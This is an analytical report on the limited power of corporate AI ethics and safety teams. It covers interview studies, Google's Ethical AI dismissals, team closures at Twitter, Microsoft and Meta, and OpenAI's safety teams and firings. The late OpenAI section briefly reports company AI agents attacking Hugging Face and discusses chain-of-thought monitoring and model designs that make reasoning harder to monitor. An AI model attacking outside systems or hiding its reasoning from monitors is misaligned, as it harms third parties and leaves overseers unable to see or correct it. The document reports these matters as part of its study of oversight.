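For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff, and observed industry events in 2022. They call the staff *ethics entrepreneurs*. Management had given the staff little authority or money, so they had to win support one colleague at a time.

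*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software engineers more generally, drawing on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Some of the engineers worked for nonprofits or companies outside the technology industry. Job insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about their ethical concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. Such concerns seem to be common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of at least one project at their current company.

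### Friendly colleagues with a launch date

Product teams were usually pleasant to the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, and few people objected to the idea of a fairer product. But product managers controlled the budget and schedule, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to impress investors. Recommendations that would delay a launch therefore met resistance from people who agreed with them in principle.

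Responsible-AI staff learned to work around resistance from teams. One identified the most influential engineer on each team and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Staff also spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. This was a sensible use of their time, but it probably left some of the products that most needed a review least likely to get one.

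Many companies judge teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and an employee's promotion can depend on them. Preventing harm does not raise these numbers and may lower them. Ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues that they felt pressure to find practices that would not hurt profits. One said, "Ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money."

Showing that ethics would save money was hard. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He did not see anyone manage this while he was there. The company did not demand similar proof that the feature was harmless, so without the team's evidence it kept the feature running.

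Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had more success by raising the risk of bad publicity. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. This can work well for harms that a journalist could discover and explain, but it is less useful for harms that outsiders cannot see or that would appear only years later.

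### One review request, from first contact to launch

Suppose a company is building a phone system for banks that recognizes what callers say and decides who gets to speak to a person. The company plans to launch it in September. In May, a responsible-AI researcher hears about the system from a friend on the team. She worries that it will misunderstand callers with certain accents.

She was lucky to hear about it, because no rule requires the team to tell her and the product manager may not know that her job exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company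 was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up.

A responsible-AI researcher writes to a product manager, who says his team would be happy to help. To test the system, she needs someone to collect and label recordings of people with many different accents. She has no budget for this, so she asks the product manager to pay. He suggests they discuss it again in July.

In July the company reorganizes, and the product manager moves to another department. His replacement has never heard of the request, so the researcher has to start again. Many technology companies reorganize often. The former intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three different bosses in three months.

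By late August the researcher has her recordings and finds that the system misunderstands callers with one accent twice as often as other callers. An engineer asks what the error rate needs to be. He may sincerely want to fix the problem, but neither the law nor company policy sets a number she can give him. Engineers often asked the staff in the study this question, and some suggested 80 or 85 percent as a target. The system's overall accuracy already meets the company's goal for the launch.

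Retraining the system would take a month, so the researcher asks a vice president to delay the launch. He has little to gain from a fight with the product department, so he thanks her, lets the system launch on time, and asks the team to work on accents in the next version.

Nobody rejected her findings, so there is no decision for her to appeal. Each person who delayed her also had a fairly good reason. If the company reorganizes again before the next version, she may have to explain the problem to a third product manager.

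### Burnout and personal risk

Responsible-AI employees who keep objecting may damage their careers, while product managers who launch on time may get promoted. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected eventually to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, and in effect to have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions.

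Several interviewees said that people from marginalized groups were more likely to face this pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines. One woman of color said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. They may therefore feel more obliged to speak up, even though they are less able to bear the consequences.

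A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress, and some had left their organizations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews. Rakova and colleagues do not report how many left or why, and technology workers often change jobs. Later evidence from more studies links burnout mainly to understaffing, since employees take on work outside their formal role when a team is too small to do it.

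### What had changed by 2025

The job has become more established since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, employees often tested for bias only after a public incident or because one of them cared about it. In studies from 2023 onward, more companies had dedicated staff, regular tests and internal policies. Some employees' performance goals included documentation.

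This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the later studies mostly interviewed different people. Specialists in fairness testing, for example, will naturally talk about fairness tests. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is their impression rather than a record of what their companies did.

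The conflict with product teams persisted. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work, and the most recent ones still include complaints about staffing and deadlines. Some practitioners feared that lack of time was turning their reviews into box-checking. If so, companies may have narrowed the policy–practice gap but still have a means–ends gap, as Bromley and Powell would predict.

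Better tools have helped less than one might expect. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), a follow-up to the 2019 study, argues that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, whereas ethical harms depend on particular circumstances. The review supports this argument, since in more than 100 of its studies, guidelines and tools were too general for the product. For example, a test designed for software that approves or rejects loans is little help in checking whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

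Some employees also doubt that the policy applies to them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes work with a technology organization that wanted all its staff to follow responsible-AI procedures. The researchers set out to improve the organization's templates and checklists, but after sitting in on meetings and interviewing five people, they concluded that the bigger problem was that employees were disconnected from the procedures and resisted them. The study covered only one organization, though colleagues elsewhere told the researchers similar stories.

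### What helped

Formal review at the start of a project would have helped the researcher with the phone system most. A few of the people interviewed by Ali and colleagues worked at companies that required an impact assessment early in development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. The product manager would have had to think about accents before anyone built the system, and the review would have remained in place after he moved to another department. Interviewees at these companies mostly liked the process. The process depends on an honest assessment, since a team in a hurry could describe its product as routine.

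Support from senior managers also helped, partly because it brought money and staff. At a few of the organizations that Rakova and colleagues studied, employees had persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, and resources were sometimes easier to get afterward. But supportive managers can leave or lose interest. Several interviewees said colleagues listened to their concerns because of the interviewees' seniority, which suggests that a junior employee with the same concerns might have been ignored.

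Staff can appeal to the law without relying on anyone's goodwill. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to get support, especially at companies whose legal departments already had influence. Staff could also use a legal standard to answer the engineer's question about the error rate. But the few available studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where companies already face privacy and discrimination laws, found that employers often formally required fairness testing without assigning people who knew how to do it. According to Edelman, employers responded to the Civil Rights Act in much the same way.

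At some companies, work on explaining how a model reaches its decisions won more support once customers asked for it. A bank buying a phone system might well ask whether it understands callers, but the bank has less reason to ask about harm to people who are not its own customers.

The four studies give little evidence about the authority to stop an AI system, because hardly anyone interviewed had it. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended that employees, oversight committees and board members all be able to veto an AI system. The participants were interested in responsible AI and were discussing an imaginary company, so the recommendation reflects what they wanted and isn't evidence that such vetoes work.

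### How much the interviews can show

The studies rely largely on volunteers, and nondisclosure agreements limited who could take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed did not want to be recorded. This could make working conditions look either worse or better than they are. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, but lawyers may have told those who saw the worst problems not to.

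The interviews also mostly give one side of each dispute. A product manager might say that the reviewer's concern was vague, or that the team had already fixed it. None of the four studies compared similar products with and without a review to see which did less harm.

The later literature is larger but has similar limits. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 percent included participants from the United States, while only nine studies had any from Asia. All nine people who wrote the review had published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft, so they have useful knowledge of the field but are not outsiders to it.

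Still, different researchers heard about the same obstacles over six years and at many companies, which is good evidence that the obstacles are common. It is much weaker evidence about how often they lead companies to release harmful products, or about which remedy works best.

### Would safety teams at frontier developers have more influence?

None of the four studies set out to examine safety teams at frontier AI developers, so any comparison is partly guesswork. The most obvious difference is that leading safety researchers have rare skills. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, written during a strong job market, Widder (2022) argued that software engineers were in such demand that those with ethical concerns could find other work with little or no loss of pay. That argument probably fits a well-known safety researcher today better than it fits most software engineers.

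Being able to leave protects the researcher, but it does not necessarily change the company's decision. Her threat to quit can influence that decision if the company needs her for something it wants to do. Losing a researcher whose methods also make the model more useful would hurt the company. One who only tests for dangers is easier to replace, and an executive who finds her tests inconvenient may even be relieved when she goes. Status also helps less than one might hope. Most of the ethics owners in the 2019 study had strong technical backgrounds but still felt pressure not to get in the way.

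Safety frameworks give staff at frontier AI developers a firmer basis for objecting than fairness staff usually had. An engineer who asks for a threshold can often find one in the framework, which SB 53 makes binding on large developers. Even if the test results are ambiguous, the engineer can argue from a written commitment.

Timing may be worse for safety staff than for fairness reviewers. A fairness reviewer can suggest changes while a product is still an idea, but many tests for dangerous capabilities require a trained model. By then the company has spent most of the money, and competitors may be about to launch. Deng and colleagues report that startups found it harder than large companies to make room for responsible AI because they were moving fast and trying to survive. Frontier developers have far more money than a typical startup, but if their executives believe that falling behind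 would be fatal, their safety staff may face similar pressure.

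## Google's Ethical AI team and the ethics teams closed in 2022 and 2023

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when her employment ended in a dispute over a research paper. She was among the best-known researchers in her field, and thousands of people protested her departure, so her case is a good test of how far reputation and allies can make up for a lack of formal power.

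### What the team had changed

Margaret Mitchell formed the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Its dozen or so members mainly did research and could not order anyone to change a product. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes some changes they still brought about. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests answers to emails, defaulted to "he" for an engineer. A team member quietly raised this with an engineer on the project, and the feature eventually stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media companies, while Microsoft and Amazon sold broader services. When a product team had no engineer to spare, Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself, much as Eastern's radiation officers won cooperation by doing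 other people's chores.

The team had less influence over large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Forty employees met in September 2020 to discuss the technology's future, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started a paper on the technology's risks. Mitchell and three other team members joined them.

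### The paper and the order to withdraw it

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" collected known concerns about language models and reported no new experiments. The concerns included the energy needed to train the models and the difficulty of finding out what is in their enormous training datasets. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had known about the paper since October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it.

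Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called her to a video meeting with a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, could read her the document containing the criticisms but not send it to her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

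On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once her team had time to adjust. In the second, to a mailing list for women and allies in her division, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the leaders accountable, and suggested looking for pressure from outside. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the second email in full.

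Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, and added that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Both agree that she set conditions for staying. Her departure was much closer to a firing than to a resignation, though, because she had offered to leave later, and Google chose an immediate date and justified it with a different email from the one that set out her conditions.

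Dean told staff that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. He may have been right about the citations, but researchers normally fix such gaps by revising the paper, which Gebru had asked to do. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

### Which rules the team could cite

Google had published seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. The team could cite the principles against a product, but none of them covered when a manager could block a paper. Dean and Gebru could each cite the one that committed Google to high standards of scientific excellence. Google could also rewrite the principles, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

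The most precise rule in the dispute worked against the team. Dean said authors had to allow two weeks for review and Gebru's group had given one day. Vice reports that her supporters replied in an open letter that 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline. If so, Google was enforcing a rule it often ignored. The 80-hour limit helped Advent's interns because it bound their superiors, whereas Google's managers could choose when to enforce the two-week rule.

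Google had also tightened its control over papers that year. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new "sensitive topics" review, in which researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, reviewers asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

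*Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) describes edits by Google's lawyers to a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others on how language models can leak their training data. According to Carlini, the lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and deleted references to Google's technology. Google said the lawyers were correcting inaccurate legal terms. That could explain why they removed the word "breach", but it doesn't explain well why they removed "dangers".

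Kacholia said that product leaders were among those who found Gebru's paper unacceptable. So people with a stake in the technology helped decide whether Google's researchers could criticize it, as NASA's shuttle managers had decided whether falling foam was a safety problem. Gebru's conditions would have weakened this arrangement by revealing who the reviewers were. But the procedure she asked for did not exist yet, so she had no rule to appeal to when Google refused.

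The paper's role in her departure is also unclear. Simonite could not establish who decided to block it, or why. One Google researcher told him that Gebru's willingness to confront colleagues was far outside the norm, and others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI teams closer to the product groups. Google said managers had held back the written criticisms because they feared she would circulate them. Her co-authors at Google took their names off the paper and kept their jobs, at least at first. A less combative researcher might therefore have kept her job even though the paper was blocked.

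### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell ran a script on her work email to find evidence of discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

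Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell was retrieving her own notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since a manager's email may well contain such notes alongside confidential files, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing what she took.

An employee who suspects discrimination or retaliation usually needs the company's records to prove it, and copying them can give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her. She would probably do better to ask a lawyer first how to preserve the evidence.

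### What the protest won

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for Gebru's return at a higher level, apologies from Dean and Kacholia, and a public commitment to academic integrity (Fortune, 2020). GPB reports that the team also wanted Kacholia removed from their reporting chain.

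Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and some academics refused to review Google's papers. The conference that had accepted the disputed paper suspended Google's sponsorship. Bengio quit Google and went to Apple.

Google did not reinstate Gebru. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), it announced several changes on the day it fired Mitchell but would not say what its inquiry into Gebru's departure had found. It also declined to share the new policies with The Verge. A recording of a staff meeting that day, which Dastin and Dave heard, gives more detail on research review.

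| Change | What outsiders could confirm in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Ten teams combined under Marian Croak, who reported to Dean | The reorganization took place, and Croak announced her appointment in a public video |
| A questionnaire to assess the risks of research projects, due by the end of June | Executives told staff that some teams were already trying it |
| Clearer rules for "sensitive topics" | Dean called the existing rules confusing and put a senior researcher in charge of clarifying them |
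| Vice presidents' pay tied partly to diversity goals | Google announced the change but did not share the terms |
| More retention staff and new procedures for sensitive departures | Google announced the change but did not share the procedures |

The reorganization is therefore the only change that outsiders could verify as complete. It seems to have removed Kacholia from the team's reporting chain, though a member said the team was the last to learn of the change. The new review rules may not have given researchers more freedom. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which is close to what the researchers had complained about.

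The researchers' reputations outside Google did more to protect the paper than to protect them. Google could withhold its name from the paper, but it could not stop Bender from publishing it, or Gebru once she had left. The paper came out in 2021 with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed as an author, and the dispute brought it far more readers than a survey of existing research usually gets. Dean apologized for how Google had handled Gebru's departure and later admitted that the company's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics.

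But the protesters did not get Gebru reinstated or gain any say over the review process. In May 2021 Google announced a bigger role for language models in search. Most of the employees who signed kept working, so the protest did not delay anything Google wanted to launch. The interns at Advent had more leverage because each evening's unfinished work became a problem for the surgeons.

### An ethics team that changed a product

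Twitter's machine-learning ethics team helped to change how the company cropped photos in every user's feed. Since 2018, Twitter had used software to crop them around the part that viewers would probably look at first. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software seemed to favor white faces over Black ones.

The team tested the software on pairs of faces and published the results in May 2021. Compared with an even split, the crops favored women over men by 8 percent and white people over Black people by 4 percent. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Twitter had begun testing uncropped previews in March and introduced them on phones that May. It also released the code so others could check the work.

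This was an unusually easy case. Users had already complained in public, the team could measure the bias, many people preferred to see the whole photo anyway, and Twitter had little revenue to lose. Gebru's paper, by contrast, questioned a technology on which Google was building its main product.

### Three closures in thirteen months

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff on November 4. The cuts included all but one member of the small ethics team, according to CNBC. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter did not announce that anyone would take over the team's work.

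Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the team peaked at about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting that month, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, and that the team's work would move into individual product teams. Microsoft later eliminated the remaining seven positions during a round of 10,000 layoffs. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company.

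In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Business Insider had reported that a reorganization earlier that year, which included layoffs, had already left the team much diminished. Most of the remaining members went to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the moves would bring them closer to the development of its core products.

### Does embedding make ethics staff more effective?

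Microsoft and Meta argued that ethics staff do more good inside product groups, and OpenAI has given a similar reason for breaking up a safety team. The argument has some merit, because an embedded researcher attends the planning meetings and does not have to hear about a product by chance from a friend. She also knows the code and can fix a problem early, when it takes less work. Frequent contact helped Eastern's radiation officers in the same way.

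But an embedded researcher's manager is also responsible for the launch date and may set her pay, so the researcher faces the same kind of pressure as Boeing's unit members. She may be the only person on her product who does this work, with no colleagues to back her up, and she may not notice that another team has the same problem.

A company can get most of the benefits of embedding researchers in product groups while keeping a central team that sets their pay, hears their objections and compares problems across products. Microsoft kept part of such an arrangement, so its reply is more convincing than Meta's. Montgomery's remarks suggest that speed was a large part of the motive, but a reorganization made for a bad reason can still improve the system.

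To tell whether a company embedded its ethics team or dissolved it, a reviewer would first check how many of the people who moved were still doing ethics work a year or two later, and how much of their time they spent on it. If most had become ordinary product engineers, the company had dissolved the team. The reviewer would also compare, before and after the move, how often ethics staff changed or delayed a product and how many serious problems users found after launch.

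None of the three companies is known to have published such a comparison. Microsoft comes closest with its staff counts. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, and a year later it reported more than 400, over half of them full-time. These figures are good evidence that Microsoft did not abandon the work, but they don't show whether the former Ethics and Society members continued it, or whether product managers listened to the people who did.

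The evidence on Meta is less favorable. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk reviews of product changes. That August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, including its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The review process clearly failed, but this does not show that a central team would have done better, since the chief ethicist had also signed off.

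In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations into X, formerly Twitter, after users used its chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. The ethics team that Twitter closed had worked on different systems, and Musk's AI company built Grok after that team closed. Nobody can say whether the team would have been asked to review Grok.

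## OpenAI's safety teams and dismissals, 2023 to 2026

People at OpenAI who worried about safety had more formal backing than Google's Ethical AI team. The board could dismiss the chief executive, one research team had a public promise of computing power, and from late 2023 the company had a written safety framework. OpenAI's record since then is a good test of how effective such arrangements are when they conflict with something the company wants.

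### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. The directors were bound by the nonprofit's mission to make sure that very advanced AI benefits humanity, and investors had no vote. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

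The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they gave the staff no example of what he had concealed. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for his return. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

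The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The heads of surgery at Advent and Bayshore had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they could order shorter hours but needed the chiefs to cooperate. Toner later explained that the directors told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to organize against them if he found out. That fear was probably reasonable, but the secrecy meant that employees and investors had heard very little of the board's side when they had to choose whom to support.

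The board's defeat was not total. Altman accepted an investigation and did not regain his own board seat until March 2024.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because the directors could have lost trust in Altman over what he told them about safety.

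The employees' threat to leave worked because nearly all of them made it and another employer was ready to hire them. Most of the Google staff who protested Gebru's dismissal kept working. Safety staff could probably stop almost any launch if they could organize a similar threat. But they would have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to risk their shares to delay a launch, whereas in 2023 the shares were a reason to join the threat.

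### Twenty percent of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Training and testing large models takes many specialized processors, so this mattered more to researchers than money. But executives still decided each month who got the processors.

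Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units by July 2027. It could provide five units a year, or almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth, so nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken its promise. Anything the company bought after July 2023 did not count, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI grew.

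In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly denied its Superalignment team's requests for processors and that the team had never come close to receiving the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was moving the work into its other research.

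When five senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence and dedicated the computing power "to this effort". If the promise covered the whole company, OpenAI could count work it needed anyway to sell its products, such as teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept the promise under either interpretation without figures on how it divides its processors.

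### Agreements not to criticize, and an earlier dismissal

Leike could criticize OpenAI when he left, but other employees had reason to think they could not. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

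Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI never used the power, but that is weak reassurance, because it would have no reason to take shares from former employees who stayed quiet for fear of losing them. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the threat and told most former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

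OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, that April over an alleged leak. He disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had removed sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

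Aschenbrenner had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies. He said the company gave him a formal warning for sending it and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Nobody has published the document he shared or the company's findings.

### Three more teams

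The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for very advanced AI, but it had no vote on releases. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and did not claim that the company had pushed him out. OpenAI reassigned the rest of his team.

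OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's six or seven members to other jobs and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization. The team mostly worked on communication, so disbanding it probably didn't remove a check on the company's products.

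The Preparedness team had a more important job, testing models for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide, and a board committee can overrule them. The testers cannot stop a release themselves, but the advisory group, executives and board committee all rely on their findings.

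In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two sides disagree about little. Both accept that senior people in existing teams now handle separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these people all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and says that they still make up a Preparedness team.

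Someone still has to combine the separate results, because a model that falls just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks and for improving other AI systems might be more dangerous than either result suggests. Jain may well be doing this work. Constantin concluded that no single team had a complete view, but wrote that before OpenAI had named Jain and without first asking the company for comment. Settling the question would require knowing how many people work on combining the results and whether they had more or less time for it before July.

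Three people in related jobs had also recently left: Achiam, the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar. But the same article, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), also lists the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer among recent departures. OpenAI reorganizes often and loses senior people from many parts of the company, so the end of a safety team is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than it would be at a stable company. Turnover can still seriously weaken a promise, as it did when the two people best placed to demand the promised 20 percent left in the same week.

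### How the leak investigation reached three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. All three worked on safety and had argued that people should be able to read how an AI model reasons.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person who reads these steps can sometimes see that a model is planning something it should not. OpenAI's researchers used them to work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to keep such monitoring possible. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI and three other large AI companies.

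The Wall Street Journal later reconstructed the months before the dismissals in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

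Balesni did what the research on issue selling recommends. He had allies and a specific solution, and he took it to people with the power to act. He says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, run a limited inquiry. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not see enough. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

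On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information confidential information.

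Security officers saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set Signal to delete messages in their chats with Greenblatt after a fixed time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On October 9 it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's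 commitment to safety*, which also includes the researchers' replies. The table compares the two accounts and adds records that could help decide between them.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they did wrong | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to outsiders, and OpenAI never explained the charge in writing | The policies, and a dated list of violations |
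| Talking to Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, though this was not the only reason | Balesni had permission, talking to METR was Korbak's job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | The permissions, and any messages that survive |
| Wang and an executive's email | It told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed the inbox, but says the access itself was not the problem | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access logs and her requests to the IT department |
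| The real reason | Misconduct | Outspokenness about safety, or work with outside researchers | How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things |

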